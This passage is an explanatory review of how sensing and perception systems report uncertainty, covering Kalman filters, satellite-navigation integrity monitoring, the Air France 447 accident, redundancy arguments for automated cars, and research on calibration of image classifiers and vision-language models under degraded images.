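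The drift does leave a trace in the differences, which tend to fall in one direction. Over 100 updates they average 0.96 metres, nearly five times what noise alone would typically produce. Software that tracks this average can raise an alarm, but only after the estimate has gone badly wrong. A reference that doesn't drift with the sensor, such as a second sensor of another type, gives an earlier warning. Detecting misaligned cameras and lidars requires similar long-run comparisons.

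### How a filter becomes overconfident

A standard Kalman filter calculates its stated uncertainty from noise settings that an engineer chose, and the readings themselves have no influence on it. Suppose the engineer measured a lidar's noise in clear air and entered a standard deviation of 1 metre. Fog then raises the true figure to 4 metres, and nobody changes the setting. After averaging 16 readings of a fixed distance, the filter's stated and actual standard deviations are

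stated: 1/√16 = 0.25 m; actual: 4/√16 = 1 m

The filter's stated 99% range extends 0.64 metres either side of the estimate, but the true distance lies inside it only 48% of the time. Its confidence is poorly calibrated, even though the filter contains no neural network. Its rejection test would also throw out about half of the readings because they are noisier than the setting allows.

Here again, the differences between readings and predictions can reveal the problem. With correct settings, their squared normalised values average about 1, and in this example they would average 16 if the filter kept every reading. Some filters raise their noise settings when the average climbs, but larger settings also let more faults through. If the expected standard deviation in the robot example were 8 metres instead of 2, the 107-metre reading would score 0.77 and pass.

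### Protection levels in satellite navigation

A crew landing an aircraft needs a best estimate of its position and needs to know whether the error in that estimate could be large enough to matter. Satellite-navigation receivers for aviation check this through integrity monitoring, which has three steps.

A satellite navigation receiver first checks whether its measurements agree with one another. It needs signals from four satellites to work out its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth signal lets it detect that one measurement is faulty, and a sixth lets it identify and exclude that measurement.

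Next comes the protection level, a bound that the true position error should almost never exceed without a warning. Its size depends on where the satellites are in the sky and on how large the errors in their signals could be. In a simplified form for height,

protection level = 5.33 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the height error. The factor 5.33 corresponds to a chance of about one in ten million that an error following a bell curve is larger than the bound.

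Finally, the receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the current manoeuvre. For one common type of approach, which guides an aircraft down to 200 feet above the runway, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres. If σ is 5 metres, the protection level is 26.7 metres and the crew can use the guidance. If the receiver loses satellites and σ rises to 8 metres, the protection level is 42.6 metres and the receiver withdraws the guidance.

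The actual error may be only one metre when the receiver withdraws the position. The receiver cannot measure that error, so it follows an explicit rule and withdraws the position whenever it can no longer guarantee that the error is small enough. A learned detector's confidence score comes with no such guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about errors are correct. On a city street, buildings can reflect several satellites' signals at once and cause errors that the formula doesn't cover. An attacker can do worse by broadcasting a full set of false signals that agree with one another, so that the protection level stays small even though the position is wrong.

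### Air France 447: a correct alarm and a failed handover

Withdrawing a reading helps only if the crew or the automation can carry on without it. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) records that the measured airspeeds became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections.

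The aircraft's systems detected the degradation and stopped relying on the data, as a designer would want. Two copilots were at the controls because the captain had gone to rest. Within seconds, the one flying had pulled the nose up to 11°, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and recovered 15 seconds before a continuous stall warning began, but the copilot kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

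A check on the inputs may have made the stall harder to recognise. As the aircraft fell, with an angle of attack above 40°, all the recorded airspeeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall, the airspeeds became valid again and the warning resumed. The warning system had no separate signal for invalid data, so it was silent both when it lacked valid airspeeds and when there was no danger of a stall.

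According to the BEA's training records, all three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 season. But FlightGlobal reports that the agency found none of them had been trained for losing airspeed data at high altitude. The handover therefore left a startled crew with an aircraft that was harder to fly and a problem they had not met in that form. Before the ice, the aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5° up. An automatic mode that held that attitude and the existing thrust would probably have been enough for most of the half-minute gap.

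Pilots can also check their airspeed display by prediction, because a given nose angle and engine power produce a known airspeed. The A321 crew of 2014 used tables in their handbook to confirm that their display was right. The Air France crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. Molloy and McDermid point out that car drivers get far less training than airline pilots, which is a reason to expect less of drivers when a car suddenly hands over control.

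### Do independent channels multiply into tiny failure rates?

If one sensing system fails once in 10,000 hours, two independent ones should almost never fail together. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated*, a paper by an engineer at Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, applies this argument to automated cars. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar. Each runs for an average of 10,000 hours between failures serious enough to threaten a crash, so the chance that both fail is

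10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

or once in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver. The paper's own figure for human drivers is one injury crash in 50,000 hours, which makes it 2,000 times.

The argument is appealing because it would make testing practical. Nobody can drive a car for 100 million hours to prove that it is safe, and a software update would mean starting again, but Weast estimates that 100 cars could demonstrate 10,000 hours for each channel in a few months. Separating the channels also means that a car can continue on one if mud covers a lens in the other, whereas a system that needs camera, radar and lidar data together may fail.

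The multiplication leaves out how long a failure lasts. If each channel fails λ times per hour and stays failed for τ hours, the two failures overlap at a rate of about 2λ²τ. With λ at 10⁻⁴, failures that last one second coincide about once in 180 billion hours. If mud stays on a lens for a day and a fault in the other channel goes unnoticed for as long, the two coincide about once in 2 million hours.

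Common-cause failure does more damage to the argument. Let β be the share of each channel's failures that have a cause disabling both channels. Keeping Weast's simple multiplication for the rest, the rate of double failures is

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Average time between double failures | Compared with 50,000 hours for a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours | 2,000 times longer |
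| 0.01% | 50 million hours | 1,000 times longer |
| 1% | 1 million hours | 20 times longer |
| 10% | 100,000 hours | 2 times longer |

If one failure in a hundred affects both channels, double failures become about 100 times as frequent. A third channel does not help if the same cause disables it too. Even in the bottom row, two channels are much better than one, but they fall far short of the advertised figure.

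Bad conditions can have this effect even if no single event disables both channels. Suppose that all failures happen in the 1% of hours with heavy rain or low sun. Each channel then fails at a rate of 10⁻² per hour in those conditions, to give the same overall average of 10⁻⁴. Even if the failures are independent of each other within those hours, the overall rate of double failures is

0.01 × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour

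which is 100 times the rate from multiplying the averages.

Weast's calculation also works only if the car reacts when either channel reports an obstacle. That rule lets each channel catch obstacles the other misses, but it also makes the car respond to false alarms from both. Weast regards false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance, but acknowledges that drivers often follow too closely.

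In aviation, sensors have failed together because of water from a single rinse, ice crystals at one altitude or a mistake by a maintenance crew. A shared design can also be the cause. After the A321 dive, EASA, the European aviation regulator, concluded that certain makes of angle-of-attack sensor appeared more susceptible to adverse conditions than a newer type. All three of these sensors on that A321 were the same model.

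Some remedies are simple. AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024, lost height* reports that the Superjet's manufacturer urged operators not to let one mechanic replace more than one angle-of-attack sensor on the same aircraft. The equivalent for cars is to review each shared part, such as the power supply, clock, windscreen and data-merging software, and separate whatever can be separated.

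It is much harder to prove that the remaining overlap is small enough. To keep double failures near one in 100 million hours, no more than about one failure in 10,000 can have a common cause. Testing each channel separately does not measure that share. Measuring it directly would require observing both channels through at least 10,000 failures, which would take 100 million hours of driving at one failure per 10,000 hours.

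## Why learned perception can stay confident on poor input

A Kalman filter becomes overconfident when an engineer's noise setting no longer matches the sensor. A learned classifier has no such setting to check. It produces its answer and its confidence with the same calculation, which it learned from one particular set of images.

### From scores to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences. In the notation of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, slightly simplified, it reads

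confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_k is the score of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a patch of an image scores 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "empty road". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "pedestrian" is 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

| Scores | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
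| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2, 0.5, 0 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |

Doubling the scores raises the confidence to 99.7%, although the image contains no new evidence, and shrinking the scores lowers the confidence. Whether a degraded image lowers the confidence therefore depends on how the degradation changes the scores.

The network's confidences always add up to 100% across the classes it knows, which leaves no room for "none of these". For example, a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a picture of a pizza (Miani, 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*).

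Training determines how large the scores become. The usual penalty for a training image is −ln(p), where p is the confidence in the correct class. Doubling the scores for the patch above cuts the penalty from 0.066 to 0.003 if the patch shows a pedestrian, but raises it from 3.07 to 6.00 if it shows a cyclist. Doubling therefore lowers the average penalty whenever more than about 98% of such training patches show pedestrians and the rest show cyclists. A large network can learn to classify nearly all of its training images correctly, so training keeps widening the gaps between scores even if the network gets only 90% of new images right. Because the penalty covers only training images, it doesn't directly limit the scores for kinds of images that the training set lacks.

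### Why blur and specks can have opposite effects

Confidence often falls on unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets and found that their outputs usually drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights that respond to patterns common in training. An unfamiliar image matches fewer of those patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. Those constants produce an output close to the best guess possible without seeing the image, which for a classifier is each class's share of the training set.

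Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. When they blurred the faces, its estimates moved toward a constant value. When they instead added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into bright or dark specks, the estimates moved away from that value and rose. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks use fine texture as a shortcut, and that changes in weather, lighting or sensor alter fine texture most. They removed fine detail from some of the training images and added a safeguard to keep the network from becoming underconfident on normal ones. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, this cut one measure of calibration error by 40%.

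A reasonable first guess for a test plan is that degradations which remove patterns lower confidence and those which add patterns raise it, but this is not a rule. Noise adds patterns, yet it pushed a classifier of small photographs towards the constant. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when this drift will occur.

A detector that drifts towards its best blind guess isn't always cautious either. If 95% of the training patches showed empty road, a detector looking into thick fog would drift towards a 5% chance of an obstacle. In the earlier example, 5% was far more than enough to justify slowing down. But many detectors report only objects that score above some threshold, such as 50%, so the car would drive on even if the 5% were accurate.

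### ReLU networks far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of one common family of networks approaches 100% far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

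If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From there, each class's score changes at a constant rate. The rates differ between classes, so the gap between the leading score and the others grows without limit. For example, if the scores are 4, 1 and 0 at some point and grow in proportion to the factor, doubling the factor gives 8, 2 and 0, and tripling it gives 12, 3 and 0, which puts confidence in the leading class at 99.99%. A depth camera that switches from metres to millimetres would produce this kind of input, with every reading 1,000 times too large.

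The theorem applies only to networks that are piecewise linear throughout, which includes standard convolutional networks with ReLU units and ordinary pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical rates in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in practice. The result holds for almost every direction. The most restrictive condition is that inputs must be able to grow without limit, because pixel values are bounded.

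In an experiment, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. When they clipped the enlarged values back to the valid pixel range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8, clipping leaves about seven pixels in eight at their maximum value, much as severe overexposure would. But the starting images were noise, so the experiment is weak evidence about how confident a network would be when viewing a street in low sun.

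Dividing all scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, does not solve this problem. If the constant is 2, the network still reaches the same confidence once the input is about twice as far from the training data. Refusing to answer below some confidence threshold also fails, because the network's confidence on these distant inputs is high. Not every learned model behaves this way. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from the data.

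### What later work offers in reply

In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), Meinke and Hein built what they believe was the first modified ReLU classifier with provably low confidence far from its training data. Other researchers have kept the ordinary network and changed its last step.

A Bayesian network uses a range of plausible values for its weights instead of a single value for each. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, did this for the last layer alone. With two classes, the score that sets the confidence is then approximately

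average score / √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the score)

Far from the data, the average and the square root both grow in proportion to the distance d, so their ratio levels off. If the average is 4d and the standard deviation 8d, the confidence settles at 69%. If the standard deviation is only 2d, it settles at 96%, which is below 100% but not cautious. The same three researchers addressed this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) by adding a variance that grows with the cube of the distance, which brings the confidence down to an even split. Combining several networks isn't enough by itself. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several common measures of uncertainty still settle at fixed values far from the data when all the combined networks use ReLU units.

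In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) added an extra class for unfamiliar input, whose score depends on the squares of the network's internal values. If the score for "pedestrian" is 4d at distance d from the training data and the extra class's score is 0.1d², the extra class scores higher once d exceeds 40. Their proof doesn't cover inputs closer to the training data, so they also trained the extra class on a separate set of unfamiliar images.

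The theorem does not apply to some networks, including those with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size for each input. Vision transformers, which are widely used image models, contain many such layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one of these layers keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network within a limit, and its experiments on ordinary networks agree. But limited scores can still express high confidence, as scores of 8, 2 and 0 do. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother alternative, doesn't help by itself. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements in which outputs still grew without limit.

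The theorem matters most to designers of networks that take raw numbers, such as distances or speeds, as input. A range check on those inputs removes much of the risk. The theorem explains little about overconfidence in mud, fog or glare, which still produce valid pixel values. Not all networks are overconfident to begin with. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models were underconfident on ordinary photographs.

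### "I cannot tell" is rarely in the training set

Training sets seldom contain bad images labelled "don't answer". Engineers often darken or blur training images, but they usually keep the original label because they want the model to recognise a pedestrian through the blur. This makes the model more accurate on blurred images. It can also teach the model to be less confident at levels of blur where it keeps getting training images wrong, but it doesn't give the model a way to decline to answer.

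Kang and colleagues tested what happens when training includes that option. Their model predicted a reward for each possible action: +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On those terms, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 80%. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

As images got noisier, the model's predicted rewards drifted towards these blind averages, which make abstaining the best choice, so it abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because its predictions showed the same kind of drift but had no cautious action to drift towards.

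Training a network to be less confident on one kind of bad input may not make it less confident on another. Hein and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when shown noise images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its error rate on normal images did not rise. But on photographs of objects from other categories, its average confidence was 76.4% before and after retraining. So an engineer who adds black frames to a training set should test separately for fog.

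### Filling gaps from context or another sensor

Learned models also stay confident because they are good at filling in missing information. Roads are predictable because lane markings continue and the stretch beyond a parked van is usually empty. A network that has learned these regularities can use the surrounding pixels to infer what is in a part of the image obscured by glare. Training rewards this because the inference is usually right, but it will be wrong when the obscured part contains something unusual, such as a person walking on a motorway. Models that combine images and text can even describe an image they were never given.

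A second sensor can have the same effect. Suppose a network adds up evidence from a camera and a lidar, and the lidar supplies 3 of the 4 points for "pedestrian" and the only point for "cyclist". If the camera goes black and contributes nothing, the scores become 3, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls only from 94% to 84%. That confidence may be justified if the lidar alone is right 84% of the time in such cases, but finding out requires measuring accuracy with the camera switched off. If the camera freezes instead, its old image keeps contributing its point and the confidence stays at 94%.

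### Engineered and learned perception compared

Engineered perception means hand-written rules and physical formulas, like the voting and prediction checks in aircraft. The table compares it with learned perception.

| | Engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Did the designer list the faults? | Yes, each check targets a fault that someone named | Mostly not; the response to a fault depends on the training examples |
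| What does the uncertainty number mean? | A spread or bound that follows from stated assumptions | A rescaled score that matches accuracy only where someone has checked |
| How does an unforeseen fault show? | Often as a reading that passes every check | Often as a normal-looking answer, sometimes with lower confidence |
| How far can tests cover the faults? | One listed fault at a time, sometimes with a proof | Only by sampling, and again after each retraining |
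| How well does it use weak evidence? | Poorly, since a rule needs a clear signal | Well, if similar cases were in the training data |

Engineers test written rules and learned networks differently because they build them differently. Molloy and McDermid point out that learned functions are a problem for classical safety analysis because nobody explicitly specifies what they should do. An analyst can ask what happens if a braking function acts when it shouldn't or fails to act when it should. If the function is a written rule, the analyst can then trace the causes through the code, but with a network the analyst mostly has to run it and see. Molloy and McDermid add that such networks do better than people in some scenes and worse in others, so drivers have trouble anticipating their failures, and that an overnight software update can change the pattern of failures.

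Engineered systems have a smaller advantage over learned ones in estimating uncertainty than it appears, because protection levels and Kalman filters are also only as good as their assumptions. Their advantage is that those assumptions are written down, so engineers can check them.

Learned perception recognises objects far better than hand-written rules do. ConvNeXt, one of the image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested, picks the right one of 1,000 categories for 86.2% of photographs, and no set of hand-written rules comes close. A rule that looks for two legs and a head misses someone in a long raincoat behind a parked car. A network can combine a faint outline, some movement and the position at the kerb, none of which would be enough alone. In rain or at dusk, the car may detect the person only because the network can do this, so replacing it with rules whose limits are better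 understood could easily make the car more dangerous.

Hand-written checks can also fail silently when a fault occurs that nobody listed. The voting rule on the A320 over Perpignan could not handle two vanes frozen at similar values. A check for missing camera frames will miss a faulty driver program that resends the last frame with a new time stamp.

### Combining the two

Most practical systems combine hand-written checks with a learned network. In the simplest arrangement, software checks that each frame is new, complete and neither too dark nor too bright before passing it to the network. This blocks frames with those faults however confident the network would have been, but a foggy frame of normal average brightness still gets through.

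Another common design feeds a learned detector's output into a Kalman filter. The filter can reject a reading in which a pedestrian seems to jump seven metres between frames, but it has nothing to reject if the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame. The detector could at least give the filter a better noise setting by outputting a standard deviation with each position. Kang and colleagues found that networks of this type tended to output larger standard deviations on less familiar images, which is what the filter needs in fog. But the age-estimating network was also of this type, and specks lowered its standard deviation when they should have raised it.

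Tsai's filter for an indoor robot's depth camera applies a fixed threshold to a network's reliability scores. Engineers can easily inspect and adjust the threshold, but the scores are learned and may be wrong under a kind of glare that was missing from the network's training data.

Rocha and colleagues propose judging such mixtures by the rule that an output inherits the limits of every learned component on the path that computes it, and of no others. For example, a dazzled camera can impair a car's emergency braking if the brake waits for a camera network to confirm that a radar echo is a real obstacle, but not if the brake acts directly on the distance measured by radar. However, a car that brakes directly on radar will also brake for some harmless echoes that the network would have dismissed.

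The same work shows that a monitor measuring how far an input lies from the training data can reject inputs that a model could answer correctly. In a test on a mathematical wave, a model that had found the exact formula could show that the training data settled the answer for 56.3% of the distant test points. A group of neural networks gave confident wrong answers on those points. Distance-based measures ranked the same points as the most uncertain, so a monitor using such measures would have abstained even though the formula gave the right answer. This favours formulas for things like braking distance, where the physics is known, but helps less with recognising a pedestrian, for which nobody has a formula.

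## Measuring whether confidence falls as images get worse

Kang and colleagues could not predict which degradations would lower a network's confidence, so engineers have to measure the effect for each model. The usual test is to take images with known answers, degrade them in controlled steps, and track accuracy and confidence together. If accuracy falls much further than confidence, the model is overconfident on the degraded images, where its users most need a warning.

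### Grading the degradation

A tester first lists the degradations likely to affect the camera's images. Software then applies each one to the same set of images at several severity levels, from slight to extreme. Because the images are otherwise identical, any change in the results comes from image quality. For each original and degraded image, the tester records whether the model answered correctly, how confident it was and whether it declined to answer.

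Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for such tests with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five levels each, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They used several levels because the same kind of noise can be harmless when weak and destructive when strong. They discouraged researchers from training networks on the test's corruptions, and cited earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to others.

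The ImageNet-C scores measure only errors. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also measured confidence and compared several ways of estimating it. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the degradation increased, and good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to degraded ones. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks worked best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

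The same severity level can represent different physical changes in different tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) applied the same motion blur to several sets of satellite images, but one pixel covers a different distance on the ground in each set. Level 3 of one degradation can also do far more damage than level 3 of another. Test results are easier to interpret if they include the physical setting, such as "brightness cut to 15%", next to the level.

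### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the two figures within each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 87% confidence and 22 of them are right. There is only one group, so

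ECE = (100/100) × |0.22 − 0.87| = 0.65

Sorting the answers into groups stops opposite errors from cancelling. Say a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 45 are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, but its ECE is 0.30.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, so testers should also report average confidence minus accuracy. ECE is also unreliable for small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers spread evenly over ten confidence groups, chance alone will typically produce an ECE of about 0.10.

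### Why a constant confidence can look well calibrated

A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its confidence can't help a person decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Ovadia and colleagues make the same point about a model that ignores its input and always outputs how common each class is.

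Error-detection AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose four right answers have confidences of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

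The table shows three invented models that each get 80 of 100 answers right.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 96% on 50 answers (48 right) and 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
| 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one | 0.19 | 1.00 |

A tester needs both measures, because the last model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who takes its 98% literally will trust answers that are all wrong.

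### Two small models in poor light

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) used both measures on Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two models that take images and text and produce text. Both are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Each model had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous tested the clean photographs and versions degraded by compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and reduced resolution, each at three levels. This gave 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models.

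Ferdous recorded two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model computes for each token, or short piece of text, in its answer. Ferdous averaged these probabilities over the answer.

Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed at 87% or more under every type of damage except low light. At the most severe low-light level, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what random guessing among four options would achieve. Stated confidence fell by only 0.03, to 0.87, and token probability fell by 0.06. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy gives the ECE of 0.65 in the worked example.

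| Condition (Qwen2-VL) | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability detected errors well except in the most severe low light, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99 in every other condition that had errors. SmolVLM showed a similar but weaker pattern. Its token probability had an AUROC of only 0.54 in severe low light, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and between 0.62 and 0.96 in other conditions. Ferdous could hardly test SmolVLM's stated confidence, because the model gave a usable number in only one of 15 trial attempts.

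In each of four conditions, including clean images, Qwen2-VL made only one mistake in about 100 answers, so the AUROC depends entirely on where that mistake ranks. Ferdous nevertheless calls the advantage of token probability in these conditions statistically robust. The comparison is more convincing in moderate low light, severe motion blur and severely reduced resolution, where the model made seven or eight mistakes each. Token probability scored 0.92 to 0.96 in those conditions, and stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.61. The evidence for the failure in severe low light is stronger still, because it includes 78 mistakes.

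The study tested two models of similar size on one set of photographs, using artificial degradations. The multiple-choice format gave the models no way to decline to answer. The prompt for Qwen2-VL also included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may have led it to give similar numbers every time.

Token probability can also mislead when it is averaged over a whole reply. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that, for yes/no questions, this average mixes confidence in the answer with fluency of wording. Longer answers can have the same problem. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to the first token of a dish's name and 99% to each of the two tokens that complete it. The average is 79%, even though the model was only 40% sure of the dish. This may partly explain why token probability barely fell in the dark, but Ferdous did not test this.

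### Visible damage and unfamiliar objects

Other models respond more strongly to bad images. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) compared degraded images with clean images of unfamiliar subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the training set of a network that had learned the category "dog". Both kinds of image reduce accuracy, but only the degraded ones are visibly flawed.

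To compare degraded images with unfamiliar subtypes fairly, Su and colleagues matched them by loss of accuracy. They first measured how much accuracy an image classifier called ResNet-50 lost on unfamiliar subtypes. They then applied the ImageNet-C degradations to images of familiar subtypes and interpolated between severity levels to estimate how far confidence had fallen when each degradation reduced accuracy by the same amount. Across four datasets, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 percentage points for degraded images and 9.9 for unfamiliar subtypes.

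The next table compares these results with those of Ferdous. If a model is well calibrated on clean images, its average confidence keeps matching its accuracy only if both fall by the same amount, which would appear as 100% in the last column.

| Test | Accuracy lost (points) | Confidence lost (points) | Confidence lost as a share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, stated confidence, severe low light | 77 | 2.9 | 4% |
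| Qwen2-VL, token probability, severe low light | 77 | 5.7 | 7% |
| SmolVLM, token probability, severe low light | 55 | 9.7 | 18% |
| ResNet-50, unfamiliar subtypes | 28.5 | 9.9 | 35% |
| ResNet-50, degraded images | 28.5 | 17.3 | 61% |

ResNet-50's confidence fell far more than that of the vision-language models as images got worse, but it still became overconfident on degraded images. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the vision-language models lost much more accuracy.

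Su and colleagues trained these networks from scratch. When they instead started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, its confidence fell further on unfamiliar subtypes, by 14.5 points instead of 11.2 on one dataset, while its accuracy fell by about the same amount as before. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed but did not close.

### When calibration improves as images get worse

Hekler and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell in several newer image classifiers as the degradation got more severe, but rose in older ones. The newer models start out underconfident, so the gap between their confidence and accuracy narrowed as accuracy fell.

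A falling ECE is not evidence that a model has responded to bad images. On clean photographs, for example, ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. That error came from underconfidence, so its average confidence was about 77%. If a degradation then cut accuracy to 77% and left confidence unchanged, the ECE could fall close to zero. ConvNeXt did respond to bad images, however. It remained underconfident even at the most severe levels of degradation, so its confidence must have dropped wherever its accuracy fell below about 77%.

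*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already found that larger models and newer designs kept their calibration better on shifted data. But this benefit may not carry over to other tasks. When Hekler and colleagues adapted their models to about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with severity, including in ConvNeXt. They attribute the better result on ImageNet to how the models were trained, especially the use of huge numbers of similar photographs. A company that adapts such a model to a few thousand inspection images cannot assume that the model will stay well calibrated as images get worse.

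### Satellite images under cloud

Extensive training on the right kind of image does not guarantee calibration either. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. They trained a small classifier on top of each encoder to identify what a satellite or aerial image shows, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to the images at five levels.

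Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud level 3 and 15% at level 5, where cloud covers the whole image. Almost every model became more overconfident as the cloud thickened. Having models skip the 10% of images they are least confident about normally raises accuracy on the rest, but it stopped helping.

Encoders trained on satellite images had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than those trained on everyday photographs, for every degradation at every level. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the satellite encoders' outputs changed less when the images got worse. The classifier on top therefore received nearly the same numbers as before, with little in them that would lower its confidence. They present this as a hypothesis, because the two groups of encoders also differ in size and design.

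A classifier that works with a range of possible functions instead of a single one roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. The researchers used artificial clouds and left the encoders unchanged, so retraining a whole model might give a different outcome.

### Refusing to answer

A model that can reply freely can also decline to answer. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three commercial models of the time, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on images with five levels of noise, blur or compression. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly named an ear tag with 95% confidence. After the researchers added moderate noise to the image, it answered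 that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

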